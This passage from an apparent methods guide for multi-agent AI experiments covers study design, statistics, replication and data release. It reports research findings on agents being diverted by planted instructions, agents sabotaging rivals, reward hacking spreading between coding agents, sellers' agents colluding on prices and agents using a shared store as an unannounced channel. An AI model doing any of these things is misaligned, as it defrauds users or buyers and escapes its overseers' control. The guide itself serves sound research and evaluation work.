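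Some of the market's other tests had a good control. In one version, a restaurant's description was honest, while in others it included invented awards, invented reviews or instructions planted for the customers' agents. Only the description changed, so it probably caused any extra payments. Agents on GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted these tricks, but planted instructions often diverted all the payments made by agents on GPT-4o and two small open models.

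The customers and businesses were synthetic, and the market was static, so agents didn't learn from earlier purchases and businesses didn't lose customers by disappointing them. A real restaurant that answered first with poor offers would soon get bad reviews. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages probably don't describe current agents. But the formula and baselines don't depend on the model, so anyone can reuse them with a newer one.

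### Drawing lots for worlds

Suppose the researcher runs 20 shops with a private channel on Monday and 20 without one on Tuesday. If the company that supplies the model updates it overnight, or its servers are slow on Monday and some agents miss their turn, the two groups will differ for reasons unrelated to the channel. If the researcher instead assigns the channel at random and runs both groups at the same time, such differences between the groups will be due to chance and will shrink as the number of shops grows.

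Random assignment should apply to the unit that the change affects. Project Deal randomly assigned people because it varied the model each person's agent ran on. A private channel affects the whole shop, including the prices facing buyers who can't use it, so whole shops should be randomly assigned. If half the buyers in one shop had the channel, the other half would be a poor comparison group.

Researchers can learn more from each run by setting up the shops in pairs. They start two shops with the same stock, budgets and instructions, give only one of them the channel, and compare the outcomes. Some pairs will have a generous seller and others a stubborn one, but the seller's character affects both shops in a pair, so its effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

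Random assignment shows that the private channel made a difference, but not which feature of the channel was responsible. Agents with a private channel also send more messages and read longer prompts. A third group of shops, in which the buyers' agents have an extra channel that the seller's agent can read, would help separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra talk.

### Why 80 agents are not 80 observations

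If the seller's agent in a shop makes a mistake early, all 80 buyers in that shop may get a bargain. Treating those bargains as independent evidence that buyers do well would count the same mistake 80 times.

Medical statisticians met this problem in trials that assign whole schools or villages to a treatment. They use the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike two members of the same group are than members of different groups. It is zero if membership makes no difference and one if everybody in a group has the same outcome. For n worlds of m agents each, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative is approximately

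n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024), a chapter of a standard handbook for reviewers of medical studies, gives an example in which 295 children are taught in classes of about 30. With a correlation of 0.02 between children in the same class, they provide about as much information as 187 independent children. Most such correlations in education lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Correlations between agents that run on one model and react to each other could well be higher, and the table uses 0.3.

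| Arrangement | Total agents | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 world of 80 agents | 80 | 3.2 independent agents |
| 10 worlds of 8 agents | 80 | 25.8 |
| 20 worlds of 4 agents | 80 | 42.1 |
| 10 worlds of 80 agents | 800 | 32.4 |

Running ten times as many agents in the same ten worlds adds little information. A single world, however large, provides the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent observations, or 3.3 in this example. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore make each world only as large as the behaviour under study requires and spend the rest on more worlds.

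Even 3.2 is too high when a study has just one world per condition, because there is no way to separate the effect of the condition from chance differences between worlds. Emergence World's published figures have this weakness. One world is also too few to estimate the correlation, which requires comparing differences within worlds with differences between them.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured the correlation within runs directly. Each run had eight copies of one model, which differed only in a private briefing. In some runs, the copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. In others, they had the briefing but no discussion. Each copy answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after. The correlation within runs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight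 agents provide about as much information as four independent ones, and 80 agents would provide only about as much as seven.

The agents' answers to the questionnaire also changed more after discussion. In the first of two budget scenarios, the total change across five traits averaged 1.68 with discussion and 0.76 without it. In a further control, each agent wrote down its thoughts alone, with as many calls to the model as in the discussion, and the average change was 1.45. About three quarters of the apparent effect of discussion therefore occurred without it, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The second scenario gave a similar result. The study's title credits social interaction, but the solo control suggests that most of the effect comes from an agent having a long history of its own writing.

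Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat each interacting population as a single observation. The simplest way is to reduce each population to one number, such as the share of sales that involved a secret deal, and compare those numbers. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing populations at random from the data and then drawing agents within each. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did this where they had several runs of their networked prisoner's dilemma. For most of their tests they could do only one run per condition and had to draw agents alone, which captures differences among agents but not among runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) shows that repetition can be practical for modest simulations, with 30 independent runs of a simulated technology forum over 30 days each.

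### How many worlds are enough

An experiment with very few worlds can't produce convincing evidence, whatever the agents do. With three worlds per condition, the six worlds can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every world with a channel has more deals than every world without one, 2 of the 20 divisions are at least that extreme, counting both directions, so the p-value from this test can't fall below 0.10. The minimum is 0.03 with four worlds per condition and 0.008 with five, the number in Magentic Marketplace.

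Those are minimums for an effect so large that the two groups don't overlap. Ordinary effects require many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% of worlds with a secret deal to 30%, a researcher needs about 40 worlds per condition. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400. Researchers should do this calculation before the first run, because a study that's too small will probably find nothing, and readers may take this as evidence that the channel is harmless.

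When an event never occurs in a study, researchers can only put an upper limit on its rate. If the event has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/N, so a researcher who sees no events can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 3/N. If no secret deal occurs in 30 worlds, the rate could still be about 10%, and if none occurs in 300, it could still be about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule to reviewers of drug trials and also advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the event. That question matters as much in a test bed, because a monitor that misses most secret deals can also report zero.

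N has to count independent runs. Three hundred buyers in one shop who all behave honestly leave far more doubt than 300 shops would.

### 120 quarrels over one program

Anthropic ran an experiment in which three agents had orders to translate the same program into different languages. Each model was tested in 120 episodes of up to four hours, enough to support firm comparisons. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: settlement by force, in which one agent shut the others out; settlement by passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, to which all three agreed; and no settlement.

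The 120 episodes involved 360 agents but count as 120 observations, because the three agents in each episode share its ending. Even with 120 observations, the estimate for Mythos 5 is fairly precise: 98% of its episodes ended in a truce, and the true rate is probably between 94% and just over 99%. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two oldest models is much too large to be due to chance.

The choice of outcome matters more here than the margin of error. Anthropic classified episodes by how they ended, so one in which an agent locked out its rivals and later apologised counts as a truce. If Anthropic had instead measured whether any agent sabotaged another's work, Mythos 5 would have looked far worse. Two of the three principals also lose in most truces. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers dropped their instructions.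 One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

The test compares different models in the same situation. Anthropic did not report a version in which the agents knew about each other from the start, or one in which they could reach a person who would settle the conflict. Such versions would show what prevents the sabotage. All 120 episodes also repeat the same conflict over one program, so more episodes would make the 98% figure more precise but wouldn't show what the same agents do in a conflict over money.

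### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied the situation more, in 17 experiments on coding agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report a task that could not be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

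Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the analysis and the expected range of the result. A program flagged suspicious code. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read all the flagged code and a random tenth of the rest. This check was useful because more than a fifth of the program's flags in the first experiment were wrong.

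A comparison in the early experiments showed that the wording of the instructions caused most of the difference in cheating between agents working alone and agents in teams. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also contained a sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. If Vaid had not made this comparison, the difference could have been mistaken for an effect of working in a team.

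In live teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. However, teammates may share a problem that tempts all of them to cheat, whether or not they see a teammate do it. Vaid therefore took code from an agent that had cheated, planted it in a fixed record, and showed the record to new agents that could not affect one another. Most conditions had 84 of these agents, six on each of 14 problems. Because the record was fixed, Vaid could change one detail at a time. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents cheated. When Vaid added one line to report that an audit had reversed the acceptance, this fell to 68%.

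Planting the record made the agents nearly independent and the causes clear, but it also made the test somewhat less realistic. The content of the planted record also matters. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. A researcher who had used only the experimenters' cheat would have concluded that cheating hardly spreads.

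Other experiments tested remedies. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 cases. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule above, zero cheats in 84 cases puts its cheating rate in this situation below about 3.6%.

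The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This last comparison is weaker than the ones with planted records, because Vaid did not assign which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round. Vaid also tested whether team size or seeing teammates fail could explain the cheating. Large teams with an empty record hardly cheated, so size alone was not responsible. But 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Some of the cheating in the networks may therefore have been a reaction to failure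 rather than imitation.

A large number of agents can also hide a small sample of networks. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Each figure covers 764 agents but only four networks. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

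On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. If the submissions were independent, this would put the cheating rate below 0.1%. But they apparently came from about four networks, and seeing no outbreak in four networks is compatible with outbreaks in up to half of all such networks. The contrast between the two problems suggests that whether cheating spreads through a network depends heavily on the task, but two tasks are too few to show how.

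The planted experiments are strong evidence that an accepted cheat leads many models to cheat on problems of this kind. The network experiment is good evidence that cheating can spread from agent to agent, but poor evidence of how far it usually spreads.

### Strangers and unfamiliar situations

Agents that have practised together can produce misleading results even in independent worlds. If the buyers' agents have practised against the same seller's agent for weeks, they may do well in all 100 worlds because they have learned that seller's habits, but they may fail with a new seller.

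This worry shaped Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by trial and error in simple video-game worlds. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) divides each test into a setting and a background population of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the setting for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test. A fall in performance therefore points to the unfamiliar agents rather than the setting. The second version had more than 50 settings and 250 tests.

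The tests have two modes. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority and must cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must notice and adopt the majority's conventions. An agent that always insists on its own convention could do well as a resident and badly as a visitor. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the strangers' rewards. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' rewards as well, because agents can raise their own score by making everybody else worse off.

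The Concordia contest applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reported the results a year after the contest. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted an agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model, so the teams competed only on the program around it, and richer teams could not buy a better model.

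The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played dilemmas on a reality show. Teams could practise on public versions of these situations, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 unseen versions with different times, places and partners. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally.

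Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each situation with the skills it required, so the results could not influence the labels. Agents did worse in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during practice than in the final test. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been too closely fitted to the practice versions. A contest without unseen versions would have overrated the entries. But the final test changed the situations and the partners together, so, unlike Melting Pot, it can't show which change caused the drop. The results also reflect the limits of one small model from 2024, which sometimes produced no meaningful output.

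For the laptop shop, the researcher could set aside some sellers' agents and some products before development begins. The researcher could then test the buyers' agents with familiar sellers and products, with only the sellers changed, with only the products changed, and with both changed, to see which kind of novelty causes trouble. Each of the four combinations needs its own set of independent worlds. The sellers set aside should also differ from one another, because 40 worlds with the same unfamiliar seller show only how the buyers' agents cope with that seller.

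## Repeating a study and comparing results

Suppose the researcher ran 20 laptop shops with a private channel and found secret deals in 12 of them. Another team can check this finding in three ways. It can replay the original worlds from their logs, without calling any model, and count the deals again. It can rerun the experiment with the same software and fresh agents, and see whether deals are about as frequent. Or it can rebuild the experiment with its own shop, its own wording and perhaps other models, and see whether a private channel still leads to secret deals.

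| Aim | What it requires | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Every model output and tool result, in order, and the analysis code | The events happened, and the first team counted them correctly |
| Rerun | The same software, prompts, settings and models, and enough worlds | The result was not luck |
| Rebuild | A description precise enough to build from, and an outcome that both test beds can measure | The conclusion does not depend on one team's software or wording |

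Researchers use conflicting names for these aims. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) use "reproducibility" for analysing existing data again and "replicability" for repeating an experiment to get new data. Kapoor and colleagues use "replicability" for outsiders checking a study's claims against its published logs. A study described as replicable may therefore be one that others can repeat to get new data, or one whose claims they can check against its logs.

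Replaying the run is enough to check a claim that an agent once leaked a password. Most safety claims are more general, for example that closing private channels reduces collusion. A marketplace owner who acts on that claim will have different software, wording and models, so rebuilding the experiment matters most for such claims. But if a rebuilt experiment finds no effect and nobody has rerun the original, the original result may have been luck.

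The aims also differ in how researchers can compare methods. They can compare two monitors by replaying the same logs to both, but comparing two market rules requires new runs because the agents would respond differently to each rule.

A rerun will rarely give exactly 12 deals again. If it gives 9 in 20 worlds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 percentage points lower than in the original to 15 points higher, which is compatible with both no change and a large one. The second team should therefore decide beforehand what size of difference counts as disagreement, and run enough worlds to detect it.

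### Why the same design gives different runs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues, convincingly in Willison's view, that the main cause is the changing load on the servers, rather than parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, which many people had blamed. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can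 change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows depends on that choice.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on single coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model, program and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation, but it did change what the agents could do. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at zero, so a researcher who chooses zero for repeatability may end up studying an agent with different abilities. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero at all, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes.

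LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes the effect of server load on a model's outputs, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Researchers can use it only with models they run themselves, which excludes most frontier models.

Timing adds more variation when a study has several agents. If the student's agent answers in four seconds and the firm's in five, the student gets the laptop, but a slightly busier server could reverse the order. The researcher can make the agents take turns, which is easier to repeat but removes any advantage of speed. Or the software can record the order of events in one run and impose it on the next, which works only until an agent does something it didn't do in the first run.

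Companies also update and retire their models. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) reports dated model versions where it can, but warns that others may not get exactly the same numbers because the models behind a hosted service can change. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) ran the same three-agent experiment on three open-weight model families. Open-weight models may behave differently from frontier models, so a sensible compromise is to run the main study on a frontier model and a smaller version on an open-weight one. If a later team reproduces the original result with the open-weight model but not with the frontier model, a change in the frontier model is a likely explanation.

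Websites and tools change too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that agents with internet access find more information each year, so an agent tested next year takes an easier test than one tested this year. It may even find a description of the earlier test. Using saved copies of websites prevents this but loses the realism that makes live tests attractive.

Human participants are the hardest part of a study to repeat. The volunteers in Project Deal now know that several markets ran at once and that some people had weaker agents, so they can't take part again under the same conditions. New volunteers will have different belongings and bargaining habits, and a team repeating the study could easily mistake a difference between the people for a difference between the agents.

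A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. With the same seed, a model facing the same probabilities picks the same tokens. But the seed does not control rounding differences on a busy server, the order in which agents respond, model updates, website redesigns or a volunteer's mood. Even if it did control everything, 40 identical runs would count as one observation. Seeds are more useful for the parts of a world that the researcher creates, such as stock and budgets. *Leadership as Coordination Control* generated each team's first round once and reused it in every condition, so a lucky start could not cause a difference between conditions.

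### One result in two systems

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026) describes a multi-agent experiment that two researchers built separately. Each world had four agents on the same model, two of which each held half of a calculation. For example, one agent received a number whose digits add up to 34, the other received a number whose digits add up to 39, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. Neither could work out the other's half. All four agents shared a store for intermediate results, but their instructions described it as a convenience for their own work and never mentioned other agents.

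The second researcher worked from a written protocol, without access to the original system or its results, and used new wording first, then the original wording. At each stage, before exchanging results, the researchers sent each other a hash of their files, a short code that changes if the files change, so neither could later revise a design or result undetected. The table gives the number of valid worlds in which at least one agent read an entry that another had written.

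| Model | Original system | Second system, original wording | Second system, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5-nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | No valid worlds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

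Three Gemini models rarely or never read one another's entries in any version.

The main conclusion held in both systems. In 1,214 worlds where no agent read another's entry, the two partners never both got the right answer. When the researchers gave each GPT-6 Astra agent a private store but changed nothing else, the number of worlds in which both partners succeeded fell to zero, from 49 of 50 in one system and 47 of 50 in the other.

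The rates were much less stable, often for reasons unrelated to the research question. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to write a sentence before giving its command. With the new wording, the second system accepted only a bare command, so it excluded every Haiku world. The original system's rule would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 worlds in the second system because it put several commands in one reply, which it never did in the original. The second researcher had reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. To test whether this mattered, Abrahamsson and colleagues sent 50 identical requests to GPT-5.4-mini directly and 50 through OpenRouter. Seven of the OpenRouter replies contained several commands, but none of the direct replies did. They could not tell whether OpenRouter had altered the requests or reached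 a different version of the model.

Some apparent coordination was accidental. With the new wording, GPT-5-nano agents often saved results under generic names such as "calc" and then read back a value that another agent had saved over their own. Only 2 of the 17 worlds had an agent that read an entry under a name it had not used itself.

Another finding, the same in both systems, makes the original result look less general. The instructions told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, GPT-6 Astra agents in both systems read one another's entries in 1 of 50 worlds instead of all 50. The new wording had contained a similar instruction, so all three versions in the table shared it. Two teams can get the same result because they made the same choice, and they can only find out how much that choice mattered by deliberately changing it.

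This is unusually good evidence that a shared store can become a channel between agents that don't know about each other, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, even for these models. Both researchers belonged to the same group, and most of the original system's data came after its author had seen early figures from the second. The private-store and wording tests avoid this problem because both sides fixed the design before collecting any data and hashed their results before exchanging them. The second researcher's 800 worlds for these tests cost only $43.60, or about five cents each.

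Deck and colleagues moved further from the original study by replacing its human participants with AI agents. The participants had to agree on a rule for sharing income before learning which income class they would belong to. Both people and agents most often chose to maximise total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off, but the agents' choices were much more uniform. The agents' judgements also depended on the model and on the language of their character descriptions. Deck and colleagues warn that researchers could adjust such details until they get the result they want. Anyone who rebuilds a test bed could do the same, which is a good reason to settle the details before the first run.

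### The case for giving up repeatability

Kapoor and colleagues accept low repeatability in exchange for realism. They argue that benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because developers can train for any task precise enough to grade automatically. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail over an obstacle unrelated to the skill being measured, such as a check meant to block bots. In open-world evaluations, researchers follow an agent closely through one long, real task, which may give early warning of abilities that will soon be common.

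Five dimensions distinguish these evaluations from ordinary benchmarks. None is decisive alone, so a long project inside a sealed computer can still qualify.

| Dimension | Ordinary benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Closed environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
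| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed for incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the logs |

In one example, an agent published a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw and had information that it was being tested. In about 45 minutes, it built the app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later, even though its sound switch didn't work. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest paid for checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed how it did these checks without being asked, which cut their cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

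People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that others can't repeat such a run exactly, that groups running similar tests may get incomparable results, and that two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. A success under good conditions also says little about reliability. Judging the work takes experts, and even they may miss events in very long logs. Human help can make it unclear what the agent achieved by itself, and the internet changes between tests. To make the results more useful despite this, they recommend that researchers:

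- state which ability they are measuring and what a success would imply;
- allow help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people gave it;
- analyse the logs and publish them;
- monitor the agent during the run as well as afterwards;
- rehearse beforehand to find faults in the set-up;
- report the cost.

The researchers followed most of this advice themselves. Two rehearsals exposed several faults before the main run, and they published the full logs. But nobody noticed the invented phone number until reading the logs, so they recommend automated monitoring during the run.

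The argument is sound for claims about what is possible, but one published app, like the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, gives almost no information about how often agents would succeed. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. One run of each agent is also too few to rank two agents. If both succeed half the time, there is a 50% chance that one will succeed and the other fail. Claims of safety have even weaker support, since a single run without an incident is compatible with incidents in up to 95% of runs.

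Researchers can reduce this weakness by repeating the cheap part of the study. For the price of the App Store run, they could have an agent build the app and fill in a replica of Apple's form about 40 times, which would give a rough estimate of how often the agent invents a phone number. Without the live run, they might not have thought to measure this. The replica would not show how Apple's reviewers respond, but their responses did not cause the agent to invent the number.

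### What to release

A multi-agent study needs to publish its settings and exclusions as well as its code, because they included much of what changed the results in the two-system experiment.

| Item | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Environment version | The exact code, the rules for reading agents' replies, and any saved websites |
| Prompts | Every instruction and tool description, word for word |
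| Model identifiers | The version returned with each call, the service that supplied it, and the settings actually sent |
| Event logs | The complete record of each world, in order |
| Interventions | Who stepped in, when, why and what they did |
| Excluded runs | How many, for what reason, and what had happened in them |
| Costs | Money, tokens, computing time and staff hours |
| Analysis code | The rules for sorting outcomes and every calculation behind the results |

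A program may run a model with different settings from those in the plan. The second researcher's program first ran GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning effort, although the protocol called for low effort. In that run, agents read one another's entries in 22 of 30 valid worlds, compared with 7 of 28 in the corrected run. The original system did not record which model version answered each call, so Abrahamsson and colleagues can't rule out an unannounced change to the model.

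Excluded runs deserve as much attention as valid ones. In the corrected run, 7 of 28 valid worlds (25%) showed coordination, but the system had excluded another 22. The rate would be 14% if none of those had counted as coordination and 58% if all had. Researchers can always report this range, and doing so is especially important when the reason for exclusion is related to the outcome. In a later test of GPT-5.4-mini, half of the rejected replies began with a command to write to the store, so the rule was removing agents that were about to leave something for a partner to find.

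### What to withhold, and from whom

Publishing some of this material can do harm. Logs may contain private messages, or details of how agents broke into a company's servers that could help someone carry out another attack. Published test worlds may also end up in the training data of future models, which could then do well on the tests by remembering them. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to come across descriptions of published evaluations, which was one reason they told their agent it was taking a test.

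Researchers can reduce the risk of memorisation by publishing the program that creates worlds instead of the worlds used for scoring. Abrahamsson and colleagues' program, for instance, draws new numbers for each task. But even with new numbers, a model that has been exposed to a description of the experiment may recognise that someone is checking whether it reads other agents' entries.

Controlled access works better for material that outsiders need to check but should not copy. Approved researchers could read the full logs on the host's computers, as the investigators of the July incident read transcripts at OpenAI's offices. For less sensitive questions, they could send their analysis code to the host and receive only totals. The host could also keep some worlds secret and run other teams' agents in them, as the organisers of the Concordia contest did. In each case, the host could publish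 a hash of the withheld files so that reviewers could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

The host should not decide alone who gets access, since a company could refuse the researchers most likely to find mistakes. An independent body could make these decisions under published rules.

### Shared platforms and logs

Sharing a platform saves each team from building its own shop. It also lets teams compare methods in the same environment, which is what the Cooperative AI Foundation wants from reproducibility. Magentic Marketplace is one of the platforms closest to the laptop shop, and Microsoft offers its code, data and experiment templates as open source. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an open platform for experiments that combine people and agents, and tested it on negotiation and on pooling information, with 16 participants for each.

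Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents* proposes a broader open-source platform. Researchers would use it to design realistic challenges for agents with different training and abilities, and observe how their coordination changes under pressure. The first visible progress came in September 2026 with GlossoGen, whose code is public. By default, its agents can't run code or reach anything outside the environment. In one scenario, an agent must describe a sick alien's symptoms to a distant doctor before the patient gets worse, which gives the two a reason to develop a shorthand. Schmidt Sciences presents GlossoGen as a way to run controlled, repeatable experiments. It covers only part of the plan, since the agents in this scenario share a goal and never need to bargain.

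Common logs would help even teams that use different platforms. Xu (2026) argues in *AI Agent Systems* that agents are hard to evaluate without standard protocols and complete records of what they did. The two-system experiment had this problem on a small scale, because the original system saved the agents' reasoning but the second saved only their actions. Abrahamsson and colleagues could therefore check only in the original system whether agents suspected that someone else was using the store. There, 21 of the 381 agents that held half of a calculation and read another agent's entry had mentioned another party in their reasoning.

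A common format would need to define at least what each field means, such as whether the time of an offer is when the agent sent it or when the shop received it. It should also allow extra fields, because a study of bargaining and a study of languages need different details.

If every team uses the same platform, however, its mistakes will affect all their results. For example, if a shop on the platform accidentally showed each buyer's agent the other buyers' budgets, every team would get the same false result, and each rerun would seem to confirm it. Important findings therefore need to be tested on at least two independently built platforms, preferably with a shared log format so that the same analysis code can read the data from each.

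## Three designs for one question

Suppose five shops sell the same headphones, each lets an AI agent set its price, and the agents share a private channel. Do the agents keep prices above the competitive level, and does removing the channel stop them? Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that it has long been illegal for owners to meet and agree to charge more. Agents, however, might reach the same prices without any owner asking them to. The question is a hard test of the seven requirements because experiments with real buyers can cover only a few markets, so running many repetitions means doing without real buyers.

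### A pricing game

Economists study such markets with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers then decide where to buy. Suppose all five shops pay $10 for a pair of headphones and charge $15, and 100 buyers split evenly among them. Each shop sells 20 pairs and makes $100 in profit. A shop that drops its price to $14.90 gets all 100 buyers and makes $490. Its rivals have the same incentive, so the shops undercut one another until the price is close to $10. This is the competitive price, at which no shop can gain if it alone changes its price.

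Repeated play can make a price cut unprofitable. If the first cut starts a price war that pushes all prices down to cost, the shop gives up $100 of profit in every later round, so after four rounds it has lost more than the extra $390 it made from the cut. A seller that expects a price war may therefore stay at $15 without having agreed on anything. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Most experiments with language models use products that differ slightly, so a more expensive seller keeps some customers and the competitive price is above cost. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a version with four sellers. Each product costs 1.00, the competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four shops would charge 2.05. The degree of collusion is

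Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit at the competitive price (0.08), and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price (0.20). Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Sellers are tempted to undercut in this game too, since one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 makes 0.34.

### The evidence so far

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing sellers a GPT-4 agent. The agents could see past prices but not exchange messages. Over 300 rounds, prices settled above the competitive level. They were higher when the instructions repeated the aim of making a profit than when the instructions included a reminder that lower prices sell more. Fish and colleagues also returned some markets to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a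 sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, so the aim of avoiding a price war probably contributed to the high prices. A later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

In Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026, three to eight identical sellers agreed on minimum prices by round 3 when they had a private channel. When they had none, they still matched prices through a public board. One seller wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

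Anthropic also regards the price matching as collusion, but it is harder to interpret than the explicit agreement. Competing sellers of identical goods also charge identical prices, so matching is a sign of collusion only if the matched price is well above cost. Anthropic did not publish the matched price or the number of markets it ran.

Lee's study, from October 2026, is the strongest follow-up because it reports both. Its sellers could not communicate and ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models. In markets with a single model, Δ averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's average was low because in 14 of its 20 markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers stayed away. A researcher who looked only at profits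 would have mistaken this for competition, even though anyone who still bought paid the highest prices.

Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers had the highest average Δ, at 0.92, while markets with one seller of each kind averaged 0.02. But after Lee corrects for multiple comparisons, none of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets remains statistically significant.

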